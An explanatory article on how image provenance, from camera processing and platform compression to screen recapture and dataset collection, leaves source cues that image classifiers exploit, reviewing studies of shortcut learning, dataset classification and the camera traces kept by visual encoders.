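# How the Source of Training Images Shapes What Classifiers Learn: Photographs and Images of Images

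## From object to file: how an image's history enters the training data

An image classifier is a program that takes an image file and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Its makers gather labelled images, called the training set, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. In most projects, both sets come from one collection that the makers split at random.

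A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, shaped by a camera, its software and often one or more websites. An image's provenance is where it came from and what happened to it before it entered a dataset. A source cue is any feature that reveals an image's provenance rather than what the image shows. Some source cues are easy to see, like a copyright line in a corner. Others, like the rounding left by a particular compression setting, can be detected only by measurement. The algorithm can use any feature that correlates with a label in the training set.

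### One horse, one camera

When someone photographs a horse at a jumping show, light from the animal passes through a lens and falls on a flat sensor. The horse, hurdle and trees end up on one plane, with only blur, overlap and relative size as hints of distance. The camera's settings also affect the image. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs. A high ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting) brightens the picture but can add grain, a slow shutter adds motion blur, and a wide aperture keeps only a thin slice of the scene in focus. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) describes how phone sensors record the scene row by row, so the hooves and ears of a galloping horse are recorded at slightly different moments.

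The raw recording holds one colour value per pixel, because each pixel sits behind a single red, green or blue filter. The camera's software estimates the two missing values from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore interpolated, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) points out. The software then corrects the white balance by estimating the colour of the light and dividing it out. This can only be an estimate, because a pink flower in neutral light and a white flower in magenta light can produce the same picture.

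Lookup tables then adjust the colours to the manufacturer's taste, which varies by market. Cameras for Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid pictures than those for Europe and North America. Tone mapping compresses the sensor's 10 to 14 bits per channel into 8 to 10. Noise reduction removes grain and some fine texture. Manufacturers do not agree on the order of these steps; *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) puts noise reduction before white balance, while the 2021 survey puts it near the end. Most phones also merge a burst of several exposures into one picture. The final file is usually a JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail, with the time, place and exposure settings attached as metadata.

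Such differences can change a classifier's output. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and had each one photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They then ran every photograph through one fixed network, MobileNetV2. Accuracy was similar across the five phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's.

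To find out which step was responsible, they took the raw files from two of the phones and varied one thing at a time. Switching between two programs for developing the raw files flipped 14.11% of the classifications between right and wrong. Changing the file format flipped 9.66%, and changing the JPEG quality flipped 7.6%, although average accuracy varied by only half a point across the quality settings. Accuracy hid the effect because the flips went in both directions and cancelled out, which can happen with any network. The percentages may not carry over to current models, since MobileNetV2 is a small and old network.

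### Upload

Suppose the photographer posts the photograph of the horse online. The platform will probably shrink it and compress it again. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) measured these changes in *TrueFake* by uploading 60,000 images to each of three networks and downloading them again. Facebook reduced wide images to 720 pixels across and varied the JPEG quality between 61 and 92 (on a scale that ends at 100) according to the image. X reduced wide images to 1,200 pixels at quality 87, and left images of up to 768 × 768 pixels alone. Telegram capped the height at 800 pixels and used quality 85.

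Images tend to lose their metadata when they are uploaded. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) found that Facebook and WhatsApp deleted it, and that the length of a resized image's longer side could reveal which platform had resized it. An upload can therefore remove the camera's name while leaving evidence of the platform. Anyone who builds a dataset from the web gets images that have been through these steps but no record of them, because, as *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes, the platforms do not disclose what they do.

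### Through a screen or a printer, and back

Photographing a picture displayed on a monitor is called recapture. It is one of four operations that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call re-digitization in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. The others are scanning a colour print, photographing a print, and photographing a projected image. All four turn a file into light or ink and then back into a file, which reduces resolution, degrades colour and may warp the geometry. The second camera also applies its whole chain of processing to a picture that has already been through one.

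The best-known trace that a screen leaves in a photograph is moiré, a pattern of coloured bands or ripples. *AIM 2019 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2019) explains that it arises when the screen's grid of coloured subpixels interferes with the camera's grid of colour filters. The bands can be much wider than a pixel. If neighbouring screen columns land 1.05 sensor pixels apart, for example, the two grids realign every 21 sensor pixels, and the photograph shows bands of that width. Moving the camera slightly changes the spacing of the columns and therefore the bands. *UniDemoiré* (2025) adds that the sensor, the focal length of the lens and the layout of the panel also alter the pattern, so photographs of screens have no single pattern in common that a classifier could learn or an engineer could remove.

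The second camera also shifts colour across the whole frame, because it sets its own exposure, white balance and tone curve. *Learning Feature Disentanglement and Dynamic Fusion for Recaptured Image Forensic* (2022) mentions other things the camera can capture along with the picture, including the edge of the device, reflections in the glass, a mouse pointer and fingers. Prints add ink dots and paper texture, and a printed page may also add a border, a caption or lettering over the picture. The new photograph records only the depth of a flat surface, so the blur behind the horse stays where the first lens put it.

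Cropping removes some of the signs that an image was photographed from a screen. To build a dataset this way, Baek and colleagues first displayed a reference picture, located its corner, width and height in the camera's frame, and cropped all later photographs to match. Such a crop removes the bezel and the dark room but leaves the moiré, the colour shift and the softness. Those traces are also getting fainter. Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating S-RAHA*, observe that 4K and OLED displays minimise the physical signs that recapture detectors rely on.

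### Photographs, images of images, and renditions

A photograph of a monitor displaying a picture is an image of an image because its subject is another picture. Scanned prints and X-rays cropped from journal pages are also images of images. These differ from renditions, which are drawings, paintings, cartoons and similar depictions of an object, although people often group them together. Whether something is an image of an image depends on what was in front of the camera or scanner, while whether it is a rendition depends on whether the object shown, such as a horse, was ever physically in front of a lens, so an image can be either, both or neither.

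| The file | Image of an image? | Rendition? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a live horse | no | no |
| Phone photograph of a monitor showing that photograph | yes | no |
| Horse drawn on a tablet | no | yes |
| Scan of a pencil drawing of a horse | yes | yes |
| Photograph of a bronze horse | no | yes |

The distinction matters because recapture degrades the picture but roughly preserves the horse's coat, proportions and surroundings, whereas a cartoon may be sharp but omit the coat entirely. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorts images on this basis, counting those that preserve fine texture as natural and those with simplified or flat textures as renditions. The bronze horse is harder to categorize because it is a solid object with its own texture and depth. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) includes sculptures, toys and origami, along with paintings and tattoos,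 in ImageNet-R, its test set of 30,000 renditions.

### How ImageNet came together

ImageNet-R takes its classes from ImageNet, the image collection used in much of the research in the coming sections. Deng, Dong and colleagues describe in *ImageNet* how they started from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms. They sent the synonyms for each concept to several image search engines. To get past the engines' limits on results, they added a broader word where the dictionary's definition allowed it ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate images per concept. Only about one web search result in ten shows the right thing, so they had to discard most of the candidates.

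Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a definition of each concept and marked the candidate images that contained the object. They were encouraged to accept images with clutter or partly hidden objects. Several workers judged each image, and the number who had to agree depended on the concept, with "Burmese cat" needing more votes than "cat". When Deng and colleagues had other people check 80 randomly chosen concepts, 99.7% of the images were correct. At that point the collection held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Most researchers who speak of training on ImageNet mean a later subset made for a competition. It has 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds by the count in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) gives its size as around 1.2 million training images and 50,000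 validation images.

The 99.7% figure measures whether the object is in the image, which is what the workers were asked to judge. They were asked little about the image's provenance. *The Many Faces of Robustness* quotes one relevant instruction, "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", but a photograph of a photograph satisfies that rule. The filter was also imperfect. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* sampled the ImageNet test sets that researchers treat as purely natural or purely renditions and found that almost all of them were mixed. The choice of search engines, websites and years also affects the images enough that a network can learn to tell which dataset an image came from.

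### How a source can mislead

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where people will use the classifier. As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to separate stars from moons. The stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when either shape could appear in any corner, because it had learned location. Shape and location predicted the label equally well in the training images, so a test set with the same arrangement could not show which one the network had learned.

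Provenance creates shortcuts of this sort, and it causes other trouble too. To keep the possibilities separate, write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $s$ for its source (a camera, a hospital, a website). The training data then follow the distribution

$$p(x, y) = \sum_s p(s)\, p(y \mid s)\, p(x \mid y, s).$$

The three factors describe, from left to right, how much of the data each source supplies, which labels its images tend to have, and what its images with a given label look like.

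Trouble can start in the middle factor, when the label depends on the source. Suppose there are two labels, 1 and 0, and the image gives its source away. Bayes' rule then splits the evidence for label 1 into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(y{=}1 \mid x)}{p(y{=}0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(y{=}1 \mid s)}{p(y{=}0 \mid s)} + \log\frac{p(x \mid y{=}1, s)}{p(x \mid y{=}0, s)}.$$

The first part on the right depends only on the image's source. If 30% of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia and 3% of those from another do, then recognising the hospital alone changes the odds of pneumonia by a factor of about 14. Geirhos and colleagues recount a similar case, in which a pneumonia classifier did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that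 with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Using the rate is correct as long as it holds, but the rates learned in training are useless at a new hospital.

A classifier can also fail without any shortcut in its training data, when it is used on images from a source that had $p(s) = 0$ in training. No training image constrained its behaviour on moiré or pencil lines, for example. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the images the classifier was trained on and those it now receives. How much the shift reduces performance depends on whether the new source disturbs the features the classifier relies on, which has to be measured because it can't be derived from the formula.

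That measurement has its own weakness, because making the test set adds other effects. A researcher testing how a classifier copes with dim light may photograph a screen in a dim room, which also adds moiré, a second round of compression and a crop. Chameleon, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, is a recent example. Pandey (2026) noticed in *Déjà VAE* that all 14,863 of Chameleon's real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of its 11,170 generated images is, so a rule that checks only the width would classify almost every image correctly.

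Pandey then measured how much existing detectors had benefited from the size shortcut. Giving the generated images the same sizes as the real ones removes the shortcut, but it also resizes and compresses them one more time. To separate the two effects, Pandey built a control version with the extra processing but without the matched sizes. For one strong detector, SimLBR, the share of generated images caught fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. The extra processing accounted for 5.8 points of that drop and the loss of the shortcut for only 2.4. The detectors under test resize or crop every image to a fixed square before analysing it, so most of the size information, a strong cue to the source in the original files, never reached them.

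### A worked example

How strong does a source cue have to be before it does damage? Suppose that half the training images carry each label. A source cue, perhaps a border, points to the correct label 95% of the time. A content cue, perhaps the outline of the animal, does so 85% of the time, and given the label the two err independently of each other. A classifier that combines them in the best possible way for these data gives each a weight equal to its log odds:

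$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73.$$

When the cues disagree, the classifier always follows the source, because the source cue has higher log-odds (2.94) than the content cue (1.73). It therefore scores 95% both in training and on a test set with the same sources. If it is then used where source and label are unrelated, the source cue is right only half the time, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only content would still score 85%.

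The classifier's confidence would give little warning of its errors. In use, the cues agree in half the images, where its confidence is 99% and it is right 85% of the time. In the other half, where the cues disagree, its confidence is 77% and it is right 15% of the time.

The outcome changes if the classifier has a second content cue, as good as the first and independent of it. The two content cues have a combined weight of 3.47, enough to outweigh the source cue whenever they agree. Training accuracy rises to 96.5%, and accuracy in use is 85%, the same as the two content cues would achieve with no source cue in the data. The border is still as predictive in training as before, but it no longer reduces accuracy in use. Real networks do not weigh evidence this neatly, but the example suggests that the harm from a source cue depends as much on the strength of the competing content as on the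 cue itself.

### The tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 images in 20 classes, which its makers gathered automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag at or near the bottom left corner. Researchers used the benchmark for most of a decade without noticing the tags. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported how they found them. They compared a deep neural network with an older Fisher vector classifier, which summarises local edge patterns in fixed regions of the picture. For each decision, they traced the output back to the pixels that had contributed most. On many horse pictures, the pixels that contributed most to the Fisher vector classifier's decision were in the corner with the tag.

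They confirmed it by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it returned "horse". The benchmark score did not reveal this because the test images carried the tag too. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it) of 80.45%, against 81.60% for the neural network, although it trailed by 12 points over all 20 classes. The tag was absent from four fifths of the horse pictures, so it cannot explain the whole horse score. A cluster analysis showed that the classifier also used hurdles and other riding equipment, as well as horses with their riders.

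Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes horse and zebra categories and had already given it features for the animal itself. That explanation is consistent with the calculation for the second content cue. But the two classifiers also differ in design. The Fisher vector method divides the picture into regions, which makes a mark in a fixed corner especially easy to exploit.

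The network had its own source cue, however, which the researchers had introduced. It accepted only square images, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels along the border. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced a strip of even blue. The network learned to treat the strip as evidence of an aeroplane, and padding the images differently strongly changed its output.

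## Guessing which dataset an image came from

The copyright tag revealed the source of some horse photographs within a single benchmark, but whole datasets can have recognisable marks too. In dataset classification, researchers look for these marks by training a classifier to name the dataset each image came from. If the datasets were random samples of the same visual world, the classifier could do no better than chance on new images, so a score above chance means that the datasets differ. They may differ in source cues, such as compression, or in what the images show, and researchers can't separate the two from the score alone.

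### Twelve datasets in 2011

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) presented the method as a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros took 1,000 training images from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, Caltech-101 and COIL-100, which shows household objects on a black background. They trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws flat boundaries between classes. Its inputs were hand-designed summaries of each image, such as thumbnails and edge patterns. The best version identified the correct dataset for 39% of the test images, compared with 8% for random guessing. Accuracy rose as they added training images and had not leveled off at 1,000 per dataset.

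Some of this is unsurprising, since some datasets held city streets, others rural landscapes and others professional photographs. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier named the right dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe had many cars partly hidden by small objects.

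To see how such differences affect performance, they trained classifiers to find pictures of cars using one dataset at a time and tested each classifier on six. The classifiers' average precision had a mean of 53.4% on the dataset that supplied their training images and 27.5% on the other five. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell the most, from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

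These figures reflect both how well a classifier transfers to another dataset and how hard that dataset is. A classifier for people, trained on ImageNet, scored higher on the other datasets (33.9%) than on ImageNet (20.7%), largely because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy to find. Comparing classifiers on the same test set is safer. On ImageNet's cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while those trained on other datasets averaged 29.4%. On PASCAL VOC's cars, though, training on ImageNet worked slightly better (36.0%) than training on PASCAL VOC (35.2%).

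Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Datasets contain different kinds of scene, and annotators disagree about what a word covers. Photographers also frame objects in habitual ways, so that almost every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right. Finally, each dataset has its own sample of things that aren't the target object. To test this last cause, they kept the same car images but changed the regions without cars. A car detector trained on the SUN09 dataset fell from 67.6% to 53.8% when those regions came from all six datasets. The car images were unchanged, so their origin can't explain all of the performance lost when a detector is tested on a different dataset.

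The problem persists with methods newer than those of 2011. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found that object detectors still lose much of their accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another, even when the test counts only categories that both datasets label. The loss was often far larger in one direction than when the training and test datasets were swapped.

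### Three web collections in 2024

By 2024 the largest datasets held billions of images, and their creators had tried hard to make them varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three such collections. YFCC has 100 million images from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from across the web, and DataComp has a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Liu and He took a million images from each collection, without the captions, and trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network with 27 million adjustable numbers, to identify which collection an image came from. They then tested it on 10,000 new images from each collection. It classified 84.7% of them correctly, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

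Even old or small networks could do the task. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 77.8% accuracy, and a ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers did much worse, averaging 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

Liu and He also tried every group of three from a pool of six datasets, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It was lowest for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl, and the creators of both used CLIP, a model trained to pair images with text, to select images that matched their captions. The shared source and selection method probably explain why the network so often confused the two. But a classifier can still distinguish datasets collected in similar ways. ImageNetV2's creators followed the collection procedure of ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could,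 yet a classifier trained on only 8,000 images from each set told them apart 81.8% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Memorising the training images probably doesn't explain the network's accuracy. The network was tested on new images, and its accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per collection to 84.7% with a million. Liu and He also split YFCC at random into three fake datasets with no real difference between them. The network memorised the training images perfectly when each dataset had 100 images, but training failed when each had 100,000. Accuracy on new images stayed at chance even when memorisation was perfect.

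Liu and He then tested whether the network relied on low-level cues, such as compression marks and rounded colours. They damaged the training and test images in the same way and trained a new network for each kind of damage. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 75.1% with strong noise and 78.1% with heavy blur. It was 78.4% when the images were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 × 32 pixels. The network also never received the original dimensions directly, because its input was always a 224 × 224 pixel square cut from a resized image. Liu and He concluded that the network used more than low-level signatures.

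Liu and He's other evidence for that conclusion came from ordinary classification. They froze the network after it had learned to name datasets and trained only a final linear layer to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 27.7% when the network had learned to separate YFCC, CC and DataComp, and 34.8% when it had learned to separate all six datasets, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. Learning to name datasets had therefore produced some features useful for recognising objects, although methods designed to learn such features without labels reached 68.0% and 76.7% in the same test. The result does not show how much of the 84.7% accuracy came from those features, and Liu and He listed the exact form of the bias as an open question.

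### Accuracy after each transformation

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) took up that question in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version. They used the same three collections but trained for less time, so accuracy on the unaltered images was 82.0%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
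|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Image cut into patches, in random order | 80.2% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Image compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Edges from a classical edge detector | 71.0% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map of which regions are sky, wall, building and so on | 69.8% |
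| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
| New picture generated from the short caption | 58.1% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

These percentages are not shares of a total, because the same difference can appear in several versions of an image. A beach, for example, affects the caption, the region map, the depth and the average colour. Average colour helped identify the dataset mainly because YFCC's images are darker than the rest.

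The versions that keep fine local texture scored highest. Images cut into patches only 16 pixels wide scored almost as high as the originals, whatever order the patches were in, so the classifier hardly needed the layout of the scene. But fine texture includes both the surfaces of objects and the traces of cameras, compression and resizing, and we can't tell from these rows of the table how much the classifier relied on each. The captions are more informative on this point, because a separate model wrote them and the classifier received only the words. It named the right dataset for about two images in three.

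To find out how the collections differed, Zeng and colleagues listed the objects that best predicted each one, sorted the captions into topics and had language models summarise the differences. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people doing things together. DataComp had more products on plain backgrounds and digital graphics, such as logos and designs, and few people. CC was in between, with many indoor scenes.

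They attribute this to how the collections came about. Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, whereas ordinary web pages are full of advertisements and infographics. DataComp's makers also selected images that resembled ImageNet's and matched their captions, which favours single objects and pictures containing text. Part of what dataset classification detects is therefore a difference in kinds of image. Most of YFCC went through a camera pointed at a scene, while a logo in DataComp may never have involved a camera at all. (Sorting web images into photographs and renditions takes a different sort of classifier, trained for the purpose.)

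### The objection from image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou argued in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (April 2026) that dataset classification mostly measures something other than semantic bias (differences in objects, scenes and themes). They found it odd that a network with 7,000 adjustable numbers beat experts by 27 points on a task that supposedly required understanding content. They suspected that the network could use image size as a clue. Images of around 100 pixels are mostly from DataComp, while CC is the most common source at around 640. Resizing every image to 224 pixels doesn't remove the difference, because enlarging a small image makes it soft, while a large one stays crisp when shrunk.

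Three networks of different designs, trained on 10,000 images from each collection, reached accuracies between 84.2% and 86.5%. The same networks then classified 1,000 computer-generated textures with no objects in them. They assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp when the textures were 100 pixels wide before resizing, and 49–57% to CC when they were 640 pixels wide. Only the size was meant to change, so the networks had clearly picked up on it. However, a network that relies on size when there is no content may still rely on content when there is some.

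Shrinking each real image to 112 pixels and enlarging it again before classification cut accuracy to 68–72%, a drop of 13 to 18 points. The resizing removes traces of the original size, but also detail from the objects. Liu and He had shrunk their images further, to 64 pixels, which should leave little evidence of whether the original was 100 or 640 pixels wide. They still got 78.4% accuracy, with a hundred times as many training images.

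For the other test, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each image to 224 pixels and back, subtracted the result from the original and trained networks on the difference. Accuracy rose to 88–89%, higher than on the images themselves. They describe these differences as pure resizing artefacts, but subtracting a blurred copy from a photograph also leaves the edges of the objects in it. The procedure also makes an image's original size easier to detect. A picture 100 pixels wide loses almost nothing when it is enlarged to 224 and shrunk back, so its difference image should be nearly blank. The result confirms that size can identify a collection, but it is weaker evidence of how far the original classifiers depended on size.

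Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed measuring semantic bias without training on dataset names. They passed the images through DINOv2, a network that had learned, without labels, to give similar outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same picture. They condensed each output to 20 numbers and used K-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the images into three clusters. They then matched the clusters to the collections, choosing the pairing that gave the highest accuracy, which was 46.95%. On a second measure, which runs from 0 (no relation between clusters and collections) to 100 (a perfect match), the score was 6.6. The same procedure recovered the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs, with 81.8% accuracy, and breeds of cats and dogs with 84.1%. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better on the web collections.

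The researchers had good reason to avoid supervised training, which can pick up differences unrelated to an image's content. When they enlarged DataComp images with an upscaling program and left the content unchanged, a linear classifier on DINOv2's outputs told the enlarged versions from the originals with 76.6% accuracy. Clustering was at 50.0%, which is chance.

But clustering can also miss differences between datasets, because K-means searches for the largest groupings in the data, and these need not follow the boundaries between datasets. If one dataset contained sleeping cats and dogs and another contained running cats and dogs, two clusters might well separate the cats from the dogs and match the datasets only at chance, even though the content of any single picture identifies its dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou checked for hidden structure by varying the number of clusters from 2 to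 10, and the second measure stayed between 6 and 9. However, that measure divides by a quantity that grows with the number of clusters. If the clusters are about equal in size, ten of them contain roughly 1.7 times as much information about the collection as three.

They define semantic bias as how well the best possible classifier could name the dataset from content alone. Clustering guesses from content, so its 47% accuracy is a lower limit on semantic bias. The captions raise this limit to about 66%, although a captioning model may describe a tiny, blurred picture more vaguely than a sharp one, so the captions could still carry a little of the size cue. The pictures generated from short captions also support a higher limit than clustering does. They gave 58.1%, even though one generator made them all and none of the original pixels remained.

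Given this objection, the 84.7% accuracy can't be taken as a measure of how much the three collections differ semantically. Size alone may account for a good part of it, and image encoders also retain traces of cameras and compression. The collections do still differ in content, as Saleknia and Sabokrou also found. In their correctly matched clusters, CC stood out for people, clothing and interiors, DataComp for commercial pictures of objects, and YFCC for landscapes and streets.

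### What this means for an object classifier

Suppose an object classifier is right on 90% of the images in one dataset and 60% of those in another of equal size. Someone who knew which images it had got right could assign those to the first dataset and the rest to the second, and would be correct for (90 + 40)/2 = 65% of all images. The argument works for any pair of accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$. If $\alpha$ is the best possible accuracy at telling the two datasets apart, and an image's correct label depends only on the image, then

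$$|A_1 - A_2| \le 2\alpha - 1.$$

If no method could guess which of two datasets an image came from with more than 55% accuracy, an object classifier's accuracies on the two datasets would differ by at most 10 points. The 81.8% accuracy at telling ImageNet from ImageNetV2 raises that limit to at least 64 points. So high accuracy at naming datasets means a large gap is possible, but does not show that one exists. Changing one corner pixel in every image of a dataset could make that dataset easy to name without affecting an object classifier.

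Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, found both outcomes in one pair of datasets, ETH80 (photographs of toys) and MSRCORID (photographs of real objects). A classifier using features from an ImageNet-trained network almost never confused the two datasets. Yet a car classifier trained on the toys reached an average precision of 93.5% on the real cars, and one trained on the real cars reached 95.8% on the toys. Cow classifiers reached only 4.1% and 9.3% in the same two tests, although both scored above 90% on their own datasets. Tommasi and colleagues attributed the poor cow results to how much cows vary in appearance. The results also depended on the pictures without cows. When these came from MSRCORID instead of ETH80, the classifier trained on MSRCORID improved from 9.3% to 51.5% on the toy cows, while the one trained on ETH80 gained almost nothing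 from the equivalent change.

Liu and He tested whether networks trained on one large web collection do worse on others. The collections have no object labels in common, so they trained networks to match altered versions of the same picture and measured the error on each of six datasets. Each network trained on a single dataset did best on that dataset. Training on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, gave the lowest average error. The gaps were much smaller when networks had to fill in hidden parts of a picture, so how much worse they do on other datasets depends on the task.

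A high score also doesn't show whether the source predicts the label, which it did for the pneumonia classifier. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network can tell almost perfectly which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) traces the signal that identifies the source mainly to pixel intensity and texture. Neither result shows that this signal helps with diagnosis.

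A more direct test hides the object. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to name the object in each image from only a small, seemingly blank piece of the background. The classifier did better than chance on every dataset they tried. This bias was worse in collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100, than in web collections such as ImageNet. In the controlled collections, the conditions of the shoot predicted the object.

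The effect can be hard to find when sources and labels are less closely linked. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) tested a classifier of data-centre hardware on 9,761 web images, grouped by how many training images had come from the same website. Accuracy did not rise with that number, which counts against the classifier having memorised particular websites. This evidence is imprecise, however, because the 95% interval for accuracy ran from 40.0% to 73.3% for websites with fewer than 100 training images, and only 4 of the test images came from a website absent from training.

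## What image encoders retain about cameras and compression

The networks that identified which dataset an image came from were trained to do so. Most developers need networks for other tasks, and many start from an encoder that somebody else has trained. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These developers leave the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and build a classifier on its embeddings. If the embeddings contain traces of the camera or the compression, any classifier built on them can use those traces as source cues.

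*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines 47 frozen encoders for such traces. Of these, 24 learned by matching images with captions, as CLIP does, and 11 learned to sort ImageNet pictures into labelled classes. The other 12, including versions of DINOv2, were self-supervised, meaning they learned without captions or labels.

### Twelve parameters and two new datasets

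Four of the parameters they studied describe what happens to a file after capture. JPEG compression had six versions, combining three quality settings (75, 85 and 95) with the choice of whether to store colour at lower resolution than brightness. Sharpening had three levels, including none. Resizing kept the original size, halved the width and height, or doubled them. Interpolation used one of four formulas for calculating new pixels when a picture changes size by up to 20%. Many of these changes are hard to see. The researchers could apply them to any picture, so they used ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species.

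The other eight parameters describe the capture. Four concern the device: its manufacturer (9 options), its model among 88 cameras, its model among 12 smartphones, and whether it is a smartphone. The remaining four are exposure time (16 options), aperture (17), ISO (16) and focal length (13).

Nobody can change these after a photograph is taken, so the researchers needed photographs that still had their camera metadata, known as Exif tags. They built a dataset called FlickrExif by downloading 356,459 such photographs from Flickr, with 2,000 to 4,000 for each month from January 2000 to August 2024 and at most ten per user per month.

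For the second set, PairCams, they took the photographs themselves. It contains 730 pairs, each made by photographing the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They turned off the flash and left exposure and white balance on automatic. Nearly all the phones dated from 2018 or later, and the other cameras from 2004 to 2014.

### Predicting the settings from the embedding

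To test for traces of processing, Ramos and colleagues processed each training picture with a randomly chosen setting of one parameter, such as one of the six JPEG settings. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding alone. Because the settings were chosen at random, the classifier could not infer them from the content of the pictures.

With the best caption-trained encoders, this classifier identified the JPEG setting of ImageNet pictures with over 80% accuracy, compared with 16.7% by chance. It also exceeded 80% for sharpening and for resizing, where chance is 33.3% for each. Interpolation was harder, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected by chance. Some label-trained encoders, mostly ConvNeXt models, also scored high, although they were trained only on pictures and class names. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest.

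Camera settings needed more care because photographers choose them to suit the subject. Someone photographing birds tends to use a long focal length, so a classifier could guess the focal length by recognising a bird. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each image, leaving only a thin frame. They chose that figure by checking how well the encoders could classify ImageNet pictures under masks of different sizes. They also put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set.

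Even from the frame, the encoders' embeddings predicted camera settings well above chance. Guessing the manufacturer would give 11.1% accuracy, but every caption-trained encoder exceeded 20% and some passed 30%. Some label-trained encoders fell below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%, though a self-supervised encoder scored best on some other settings. Accuracy was higher with the mask reduced to 75% or removed, which suggests that the subject of a photograph also helps to predict its settings.

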